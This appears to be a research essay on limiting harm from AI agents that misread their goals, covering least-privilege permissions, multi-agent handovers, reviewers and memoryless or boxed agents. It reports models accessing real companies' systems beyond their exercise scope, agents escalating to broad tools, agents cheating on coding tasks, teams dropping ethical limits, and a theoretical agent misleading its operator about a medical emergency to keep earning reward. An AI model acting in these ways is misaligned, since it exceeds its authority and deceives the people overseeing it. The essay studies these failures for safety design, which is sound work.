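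In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and none of the instructions listed which systems were part of the exercise. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was in scope, partly because it was reachable from the exercise network. A missing boundary can therefore mislead an agent as well as fail to stop it, because the agent may take its access to a system as evidence that it is allowed to use it.

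Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also concludes that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, so these were not simply honest misreadings. The company took a long time to find the problem. It first reported three incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and discovered a fourth, from January, only in August. Designers should test a boundary from the inside before relying on it, such as by trying to reach an outside address.

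### Broad tools on ordinary tasks

Narrower permissions matter only if agents would otherwise use the broader ones. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often they do, on ordinary tasks with no attacker. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario gives the agent three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could complete the task. To answer a question about someone's calendar, an agent could use a tool that only reads calendars or one that opens the whole workspace, including emails and files. The researchers made calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary problems such as connection errors, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted the scenarios in which the agent used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

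Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Failures made it more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in 5 scenarios, switched after trying one narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. A person might also use a broader tool after two connection errors, but it means that an agent's reach can grow when something goes wrong, which is when it may understand the situation least.

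Telling agents how much privilege each tool has helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models on the same scenarios. Labelling each tool with its level of privilege reduced the use of needlessly broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format didn't reduce it. With an added instruction to use the least privilege, the best configuration completed 51.1% of scenarios without a broad tool, up from 18.8%. In the rest, the agent either used a broad tool or didn't finish.

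Agents can also be trained to prefer narrow tools. Yang and colleagues did this and report a substantial reduction in unnecessary use of broad ones. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for a similar purpose, and treats excess authority as a fault even when the final result is correct. But both methods rely on the agent recognising what its task requires, so an agent that wrongly thinks it should delete the tax records will conclude that it needs access to them.

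Every ToolPrivBench scenario was designed to be solvable with narrow tools, so removing the broad ones would have prevented their use without making any task impossible. But with a real task, a designer often doesn't know in advance whether the narrow tool will be enough.

### Permissions written for each task

An office agent might delete old installers and later book a flight. Permissions that cover both tasks are too broad for either. But writing new rules by hand for every request would take longer than many of the tasks. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the rules instead.

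When a user makes a request, the model reads it along with the list of tools, then writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with which arguments. An ordinary program checks every tool call against these rules and blocks anything they don't allow. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current rules *P* allow, and *A*(*P*′) the set that the proposed rules allow. The new rules take effect automatically only if

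*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that they allow nothing new. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, checks this condition. Any other change requires approval, which a developer can assign to a person or automate.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes access to the inbox and to Slack, an expansion that needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that recipient, and this narrower rule takes effect automatically. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of changes were expansions.

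CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, restricts the agent's plan as well as its tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while a second model, which has no tools, processes outside material such as emails and web pages. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate interpreter runs the program and labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it. Handwritten rules use these labels to allow or refuse each tool call. Text in an email can therefore change a value the plan uses, such as an address, but can't add a new step.

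Both systems were designed to stop planted instructions, and their main tests measured that rather than protection against a misread request. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. Progent reduced the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, or to 2.5% when its initial rules were left unchanged. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on the same benchmark.

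### How far the results carry over to misreading

Progent and CaMeL work against planted instructions because they derive the permissions or the plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. This depends on the request being clear, but when an agent misreads its task, the problem lies in the request itself.

If Progent were used on the shared drive, the model that writes its rules might also take the manager's request to mean every old file. Progent would then enforce those rules exactly and still let the agent delete the tax records. CaMeL has the same weakness. Its planning model could write a program that deletes everything unopened for a year, and CaMeL's protection against interference from outside text would not stop it.

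The remaining protection depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent and the model writing the rules each misread one request in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will misread only one request in a hundred, but if they always err together, the rules will allow the harmful action every time the agent attempts it. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o in both roles for their main tests, so the errors would probably overlap on an ambiguous request. Their evaluation doesn't measure the overlap because it assumes that the user's request is benign, though they acknowledge that an ambiguous task can lead to permissions that are too broad.

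The results carry over better to other failures. If an agent understands the task but chooses the wrong tool or recipient, rules written from the same request may well catch the error, as they would an attacker's change. They should also help when compaction drops an instruction, because a program would have kept a rule like Summer Yue's outside the conversation. Restoring the ability to delete would have counted as an expansion of the agent's permissions. But if the approver had been set to accept every expansion, as in Progent's main tests, the rule would have offered little protection.

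When Progent blocks a call, by default it tells the agent why and asks it to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. This is sensible when the agent has the right goal and has only got one step wrong. But if the agent has misread the goal, this encourages it to look for another way to make the same mistake. ToolPrivBench suggests that some agents would do so, although the tool failures it tested were connection errors, not refusals. A developer can instead set Progent to stop the agent or notify the user, which seems safer when the blocked call would have deleted or sent something.

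### Who writes the permissions

Having people write the rules avoids the risk of two models sharing a misreading, but people make mistakes too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that writing rules by hand is error-prone even with Progent's tools for checking them. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumed an honest author, and that none dealt with mistakes in the rules.

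Standing rules are a partial answer. A person who knows the office can write "no agent may delete anything in Accounts" once, without anticipating what anyone will ask for. Progent checks such rules first, and the rules that a model writes for a particular task can't override them. The prohibition would hold even if the agent and the rule-writing model misread the request in the same way. On a second benchmark, rules that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand blocked every attack, while 3.9% of attacks succeeded under rules written by a model.

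Standing rules, such as minimum protections for files, cover only what somebody thought to protect. They suit an office that keeps its valuable records in a few known folders. Where people save important files anywhere, an undo feature works better.

### What narrow permissions cost

The first drawback is that the agent can't finish some tasks. Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained task completion with most models or reduced it slightly. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools before the task began, reduced it more. A rule about a tool's arguments can let an agent message one person but not everyone, while a rule about the whole tool has to allow both or neither.

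CaMeL's cost is harder to pin down. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls it "comparatively modest", but *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, found that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 AgentDojo tasks without an attack. Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL and Progent to run the comparison, which may have affected the results. The model also matters a great deal. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) gives the share of tasks that CaMeL completed with two different models:

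| Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 81.4% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 74.3% |

Gemini completed 64.3% of the travel tasks in TACIT, another system that restricts agents, so the low figure probably reflects how Gemini and CaMeL worked together. Agents also fail some tasks without any restrictions, so these completion rates don't show how many failures the restrictions caused. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects restrictions to lower completion rates less as models get better at planning and writing code.

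*Bounded Agents* (2026) directly estimates how much its own permission system reduces task completion. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo, the reduction was 8.6 percentage points, even when a simulated person approved the actions that were waiting only for approval. Whether this is acceptable depends on the damage the agent could do, as with the step limits on the drive.

The second drawback is the work of configuration. Someone has to decide which tools and arguments each kind of task needs, then update the rules when the tools change. *Bounded Agents* counts this work separately for each domain, because rules for banking are of little use for booking travel. A small office may have nobody with the time or knowledge to do it.

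People can avoid much of that work by granting too much at the start, as the PocketOS token shows. Creating a working token and leaving it where the agent could read it was enough to let the agent delete a production database, even if the token's owner never decided to allow that. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem in 1975, when they argued that protection must be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly, and that people make errors when they have to translate what they want to protect into a very different language. Railway's newer connection for AI tools follows that advice by asking users to choose which projects an agent may reach and by issuing short-lived tokens.

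A permission can also outlast its purpose. An agent that needed the accounts folder for one job may still have access to it a week later, when the manager asks the agent to clear the drive. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that issues temporary permissions and withdraws each one as soon as the agent finishes the part of the task that required it. Nobody has to remember to revoke access, but the system still has to detect correctly when that part of the task is over.

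## Splitting a task among several agents

Besides narrowing one agent's permissions, a designer can split the task among several agents. Typically, an orchestrator agent receives the principal's request, divides it into parts and assigns them to sub-agents, which report back. On the shared drive, the orchestrator might assign one sub-agent to list the files that nobody has opened for a year and another to delete the files on the list.

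Dividing a task usually changes what each agent is allowed to do, what it can read and what goal it pursues. Each change affects the harm from a misread goal differently, and a designer can make one without the others.

Separate permissions contain a mistake by a sub-agent. If the one that lists files can't delete any, it can't destroy anything itself. They do much less about a mistake by the orchestrator, which can ask any sub-agent to act. Let *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*ₙ be the sets of actions that the permissions of *n* sub-agents allow. If the sub-agents follow instructions, the orchestrator can bring about any sequence of actions from

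*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₙ

which is everything that at least one of them may do. To rule out an action, the designer has to remove it from every set.

Caps on steps add up in the same way. In the earlier example, where each step deletes a terabyte, seven sub-agents capped at one step each could still delete seven terabytes between them and leave the office worse off than if nobody had touched the drive.

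Separate working records can help preserve an instruction or cause an agent to miss it. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues that the main value of a sub-agent is what it keeps out of the orchestrator's record, and that speed matters less. If that record fills more slowly, it needs compaction later, so an instruction such as "leave the accounts folder alone" should last longer there. But a sub-agent starts with only what the orchestrator writes to it, so one that deletes files may delete the accounts folder if the orchestrator doesn't pass on the instruction.

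An agent with its own separate goal has a clear point at which to stop. A sub-agent whose only task is to list old files is finished when the list is complete, and its task doesn't require it to change or delete the files.

### Drexler's services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies the idea of separate, limited goals to AI as a whole. Researchers studying very capable AI had usually pictured a single rational agent with a goal about the future of the world. Such an agent would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any open-ended goal. Drexler argues that nobody needs to build it. In his account, AI systems provide services, and a service typically delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He argues that a large enough collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, could do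 everything people want from general AI. In a 2018 talk of the same name, he described agents as useful products of such a system but not central to it.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translator takes in a text, returns another, and is done. Deep knowledge of psychology, history or engineering might improve its work without giving it any plans for the world. Drexler adds that strong optimisation can itself constrain a system. Training a translator hard for quality and efficiency concentrates its computation on translating, and any effort spent acquiring resources would make it worse at its job.

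This is compatible with the argument that harm grows with how hard an agent pursues a misread goal. The agent on the drive did damage because "increase free space" has no end point. If its task had been to free one terabyte, it would have stopped after one step and left the office better off. But even a tightly bounded task, such as "delete the accounts folder," can be wrong.

Drexler also expects people to keep the strategic decisions, since the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice they get. In his model, people therefore choose the tasks and services carry them out. An orchestrator takes over much of that choosing. Given a request like "clear out the shared drive", it decides which tasks would satisfy the request, so a team can pursue an open-ended goal even when each agent's task is strictly bounded.

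Some customers will want an agent that needs little supervision, for instance one they can simply tell to make money. Drexler accepts that people will want systems that plan and act in the world. He writes that services would reduce the problem of controlling such agents without solving it, and that how to avoid agent-like behaviour in a system of services needs further study. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Four years after *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler thought its model fitted the age of language models quite well. The model describes sub-agents well but fits the orchestrators above them less closely.

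### Errors that pass through every part

Suppose the orchestrator thinks the manager wants every old file deleted. One sub-agent lists the old files, and another deletes them, including the tax records. Both sub-agents followed their instructions correctly. The second received only a list of files and an order to delete them, so it had no way to know that the manager just wanted to free up space.

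*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents running the same model. In ten consultancy scenarios, agents with roles such as cost analyst exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client with a goal such as higher profits. In two software tasks, a project manager divided the work among coding agents. The researchers scored business success and, in the consultancy scenarios, adherence to the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single agents 0.72.

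The transcripts suggest that teams tended to drop limits that nobody had written into a sub-task. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did their work without raising any. When the task was to recommend news articles, single agents usually built in safeguards against misinformation, such as filters for unverified sources, but teams hardly ever did.

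Shen and colleagues deliberately set business against ethics, so they did not test misread requests. But the manager's wish to keep the tax records is also an unwritten limit, and it could disappear in the same way. The effect also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a task about treating hospital patients, but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. Better models may therefore solve much of this problem, though not reliably.

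A team of agents can also do harm when no agent misreads its goal. Suppose one sub-agent can move files but not delete them, and it puts the tax records in the Temp folder to check them for duplicates. Another can delete files only in Temp, and it empties the folder. Each set of permissions looks safe alone, but together they are enough to destroy the records. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as designed, so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

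### What gets lost at a handover

Suppose the manager does say "leave the accounts folder alone", and the instruction then passes through five handovers, each of which keeps it 95% of the time. The chance that it reaches the last agent is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

This calculation assumes that what happens to a caveat at one handover doesn't affect its chances at the next. The true figure could be higher or lower. If every agent keeps the same 95% of caveats, because they are clearly worded, and drops the same 5%, then 95% survive the whole chain. But an agent may also pass a caveat on in a weaker form, such as changing "leave alone" to "be careful with", which the next agent is more likely to omit. If the chance of survival fell from 95% at the first handover to 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% at the later ones, only 44% of caveats would arrive.

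*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents this kind of weakening. One model correctly identified an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval for sharing a document. A model then wrote a handover, and a separate model call chose an action from it without seeing the full policy. When the handover stated the condition unchanged, the last model never took the forbidden action. After a simulated chain of summaries, 97.2% of handovers no longer presented the condition as binding, and the forbidden action followed in 31.9% of runs. When the handover left the approval for someone else to sort out, the forbidden action followed in 60.8% of runs. In one example, the handover still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality.

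Ordinary handovers probably do less damage. Sun and colleagues designed their handovers to put pressure on the condition, used invented office tasks, and had the last model treat a caveat alone as no obstacle. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured losses that occurred without deliberate pressure. Its orchestrator delegated programming to a sub-agent that saw only what the orchestrator wrote. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a required field name but never passed it on, and the build failed. That is about twice the loss per handover in the example above, and it counts only one kind of detail, chosen because it was easy to check.

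Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, gives a reason to doubt independence. Liu built 56 small text games whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In a second, eight agents played one round each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

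Passing the complete history to each new agent removed the loss, so changing agents did no harm in itself. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. When each writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Liu studied knowledge that agents had worked out for themselves, which is harder to write down than an instruction. A rule the manager typed is already short and exact, and the harness can copy it to every agent.

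Sun and colleagues tested a similar repair. They restored four details to damaged handovers: that the action must stop, what was missing, who could approve it, and what to do instead. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last model to check for authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6% but left the handover damaged, so another agent that later relied on it without such a check could still make the mistake.

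### Whether a second agent catches a misreading

A sub-agent that has the manager's exact words might understand them differently from the orchestrator, which is a good reason to have a second agent review the work. An agent that checks its own work rereads its plan and its reasons for it, while a reviewer that starts with an empty record has not committed to either.

The evidence that reviewing work in a new session helps is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly different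 from the new-session score. The reviewer in the new session saw only the finished work, so it couldn't have told whether the user had asked for something else.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. A separate critic received the task but started with an empty record, ran its own checks and returned its findings for the agent to fix. This raised success by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. It increased the cost by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified. Prompting agents to recheck their own work before finishing raised success by only 0.7 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench.

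The fresh record may not explain all of the improvement, because the critic throughout was Qwen3.7-Plus, a model that had not done the work. It is also unclear whether a critic should ignore the agent's explanation. On Terminal-Bench, critics that worked from the requirements alone gained about a point more than those that also considered the agent's claims. On SWE-bench, the requirements-only critics did better in one comparison and worse in another.

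Neither experiment covers a first agent that misreads an ambiguous request. A reviewer then helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake, and the same is true of a model that writes an agent's permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers start from the acceptance criteria and the finished work, but warns that they may share the first agent's training biases or repeat its assumptions.

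Reviewers can also defer too readily. Shen and colleagues describe a software run in which an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The reviewing agent had itself written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning the inconsistency. Reviewers generally tended to run the existing tests and approve. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case where criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, and another where later agents reached a confident estimate without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance.

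The timing of the review also matters. The critics in the coding experiments reviewed work that the agent could still revise. Reviewing the drive after the deletion would only confirm the loss, so the reviewer would have to see the list of files first.

### What teams of agents gain and cost

The best-known study of how such teams fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), human experts in the study's first version examined five software frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor design or specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The dataset later grew to 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model.

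*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives shares of 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% for the three groups, and attributes them to its own agents' runs. Acting on an unclear instruction without asking accounts for 6.8%. These counts don't show that dividing the work caused the failures, because a single agent can also ignore a specification or fail to ask. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better models alone won't be enough, since a badly organised team can fail even with capable members. The Opus 4.5 results partly support this, as the better model closed the gap in two settings but not in the third.

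In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent sends sub-agents to search in parallel. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* reports that Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tests. It also reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and that the system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A single agent uses about four times as many as a chat, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*. The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, and much of its advantage could have come from the extra tokens.

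In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by giving teams and single agents the same token budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, using up to nine models and six benchmarks.

| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Several agents, results merged without checking | 37.0% | 11.4 |
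| Several agents that debate | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Orchestrator and sub-agents | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Orchestrator and sub-agents that also talk to each other | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. An orchestrator with sub-agents improved financial analysis by 80.8%, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. Agents working separately did 70.0% worse on planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

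Kim and colleagues also estimate that unchecked teams amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated ones 4.4 times. These factors measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The unchecked teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. An orchestrator did reduce one relevant error, the omission of information that the agents had already established. The rate was 8.3% with an orchestrator and between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents. Handovers can lose details, but an orchestrator that compares several reports can evidently recover some.

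Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks, and this was the most reliable pattern. As models improve, a single agent will pass that level on more jobs, so designers will have less reason to divide them for performance alone. Larger teams also cost more in total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that total token use kept rising as the team grew, although use per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

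Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* advises against teams of agents for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which includes most coding. A sub-agent is also most likely to need an instruction it never received in this kind of work.

### When division contains a misreading

If the orchestrator misreads the goal, another part of the system must be able to stop it. That part needs information the orchestrator has not filtered, such as the manager's exact words or a list of protected folders. It must also be impossible to bypass. In the consultancy scenarios of Shen and colleagues, some agents objected on ethical grounds, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The researchers also tried 90 team structures and found that these made little difference to the gap.

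The designer could let only one sub-agent delete files on the drive and have the harness send it the manager's original message with every request. That sub-agent could then refuse a list that included the tax folder, or ask the manager about it. A fixed rule would protect the accounts folder more reliably, but an agent might also recognise a tax return saved in Downloads. The sub-agent's check fails if it accepts the orchestrator's word that the manager has approved the list, so any approval should come from a record that the orchestrator can't write to.

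Without such a check, splitting the task can make a misreading worse. If the orchestrator writes every instruction and its sub-agents can delete files anywhere in the drive, ten of them could empty ten folders while the orchestrator is still reading the first report. For a job this small, one agent with narrow permissions and a reviewer that sees the list of files before any are deleted would probably be safer and much cheaper than several agents.

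## Agents that start each task afresh

A sub-agent's separate record limits what it knows during one task. A designer can also limit what an agent carries from one task to the next. In a stateless episode, the agent begins with no memory of earlier tasks and saves none for later ones. If the agent on the shared drive worked this way, its belief that the manager wants old files gone would end with the clean-up and couldn't affect how it sorted her email the next morning.

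Designers usually build and test agents to start each task afresh, according to *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026). The survey contrasts these agents with "always-on" ones, whose behaviour depends on state from before the current task. A coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks counts as always-on even if people use it for an hour a day.

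### What counts as starting afresh

A stateless agent carries nothing over from earlier tasks, so it would handle today's request the same way even if it had done a different job yesterday.

This test doesn't depend on the length of the task, since an agent can forget everything after a ten-hour task or remember every request it answered in seconds. Compaction is also a separate matter, because it shortens the record of a task the agent is still doing. It can even spread a misreading. In one session of the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the summary dropped the rule against acting and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, though the user had never asked for that. The agent then carried on from that description.

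Agents that leave themselves notes are harder to classify. OpenClaw, the open-source platform that Summer Yue was using, keeps its memory in plain text files that the agent reads and writes. The language model retains nothing, but an agent that reads yesterday's notes clearly fails the test. We therefore have to judge the whole system, including every place where the agent can write now and read later. Ding and colleagues list several kinds of state that people might not think of as memory, such as open commitments, permissions, stored credentials and the triggers that determine when an agent acts unprompted.

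Even an agent that writes no notes can carry a misread goal from one task to the next through the lasting changes it makes. Suppose it misreads its goal and spends Monday moving old files into a folder called "To delete", but runs out of time. On Tuesday, with no memory of Monday, it finds the folder, infers from the name that the files should be deleted, and deletes them. No agent that makes lasting changes is therefore completely stateless. A designer can get close by giving each task a fresh copy of the files and releasing only the finished product, but this doesn't help when the task is to clear a drive, because the finished product is the changed drive itself.

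A reset can also discard instructions that the agent still needs. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at different points in long programming and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether the harness compacted the record into a summary at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, probably because they could reread their own files. But on the programming tasks, three rules against cheating appeared only in the user's first message. On average, 0.92 of these rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. The agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have started it. Still, an agent that forgets its conversation but keeps its files may retain all its work towards a misread goal and lose the instructions that limited that work.

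### Why forgetting could contain a misreading

Suppose the manager asks for a clean-up ten times, and an agent that starts afresh has a 10% chance of misreading her each time. How many requests an agent misreads depends on what it remembers.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average number misread out of ten |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 |
| Its first reading, right or wrong | 1.0 |
| Only its misreadings | 4.1 |
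| Only the manager's corrections | 0.65 |

Keeping the first reading doesn't change the average harm but concentrates it, with a 10% chance that every task goes wrong and a 90% chance that none does. The third row describes an agent that writes down any unusual rule it infers, such as "delete whatever is a year old", and applies it from then on. Starting afresh helps most here, because each new task is another chance to pick up such a rule and the agent never loses one. In the last row, the manager notices the first mistake and corrects it for good, so she suffers at most one. An agent that forgets the correction does worse.

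The calculation treats the ten attempts as independent. But the same model reading the same words on the same drive may well make the same mistake every time, and then forgetting wouldn't prevent any repetition. Forgetting would still keep the mistake from spreading to other kinds of request.

Starting afresh should also give the agent less reason to prepare for later tasks. If it will remember nothing tomorrow, it gains little by hiding a copy of the accounts password today, unless it expects to find the copy again. But an agent without memory could still have a goal that extends beyond the task, such as keeping the drive empty, and could leave behind a script to carry out that goal. The argument therefore holds only if both the agent's memory and its goal end with the task.

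### The boxed agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out a strict version of this last argument. Their theoretical agent is called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. In an episode of *m* steps, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

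*r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₘ₋₁

where each *r* is a reward from that episode. Unlike an agent trained with MONA, it can plan across all *m* steps, but rewards in later episodes count for nothing.

The operator can leave the room only by pressing a button that ends the episode. The door opens only after BoMAI has received zero reward for any remaining steps. All the rewards it tries to maximize are therefore fixed before its words can affect anything outside the room, so it gains nothing from acquiring money, access or influence there. Cohen and colleagues call an agent like this "unambitious".

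BoMAI does, however, learn from every past episode. It considers a large set of hypotheses about how the world produces its observations and rewards, and plans using the most probable one. A human mentor chooses the actions for some whole episodes, and is more likely to do so the more BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor. BoMAI's safety comes from the limit on which rewards count and from the sealed room, not from forgetting.

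The proofs need two main assumptions:

- BoMAI gives some initial probability to the truth, both about the world and about how the mentor chooses actions. To be sure of this, it would have to consider something like every world a computer could simulate, so nobody could actually run it.
- Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which BoMAI's actions affect its current rewards by way of the outside world takes more computer memory than the true one.

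The second assumption addresses a gap in the simple argument, which is that BoMAI might model its reward as the number stored in the computer rather than the number the operator typed. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the computer. If BoMAI used the first, it might trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the stored number. Cohen and colleagues therefore give each hypothesis an initial weight proportional to βˡ, where *l* is the working memory the hypothesis needs during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. This weighting favours hypotheses that save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

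Given the first assumption, BoMAI provably earns at least as much reward, eventually, as the mentor would, while the chance that it calls on the mentor falls to zero. With both assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches 0. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes this more simply, saying that the agent comes to believe, correctly, that intervening in the outside world won't affect its reward. Neither result guarantees anything about how the agent behaves before then. The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin, consisting of a finding that, among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, those built for larger environments used more memory.

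This argument depends heavily on the room. Without such a room, an office agent sends emails and deletes files during its episode, and the effects can influence its reward before the episode ends. If its reward depended on free disk space at five o'clock, it could gain by persuading a colleague at noon to approve a deletion. Ending the episode at five would remove only its reason to arrange things for the next day.

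The room also rules out most office work, since BoMAI can only give advice. If it gave the operator a wrong list of files to delete, the harm would come when the operator left the room and followed it. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about the algorithm, Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI would answer no even if they did, because otherwise the operator would leave and the rewards would stop. Paul Christiano objected that people relying on answers that merely look good would fall behind those with better advisers. Cohen replied that once an agent is harmless, people can safely adjust the setup until its answers improve.

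### How risk changes as memory grows

Real agents are not fully isolated, and many keep memories for months. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured how ordinary memories affect an agent's safety when no attacker is involved. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice has stored notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves those notes and includes details from them in its reply.

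A rising count of violations over a long run is not evidence that an agent's memory causes them. The researchers ran agents on 1,867 emails that one employee of the energy company Enron received between January 2000 and August 2001, and violations accumulated both for the agent with memory and for an agent without any. A running total can never fall, and Enron's email was becoming more frequent and more sensitive as the company headed for collapse.

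Their main experiment therefore kept the test questions fixed. The researchers fed an agent the first 200 messages of a stream, froze its memory and asked it 40 questions. They then rebuilt the memory from the first 400 messages, asked the same 40 questions, and continued in steps of 200. The same model also answered each question without memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

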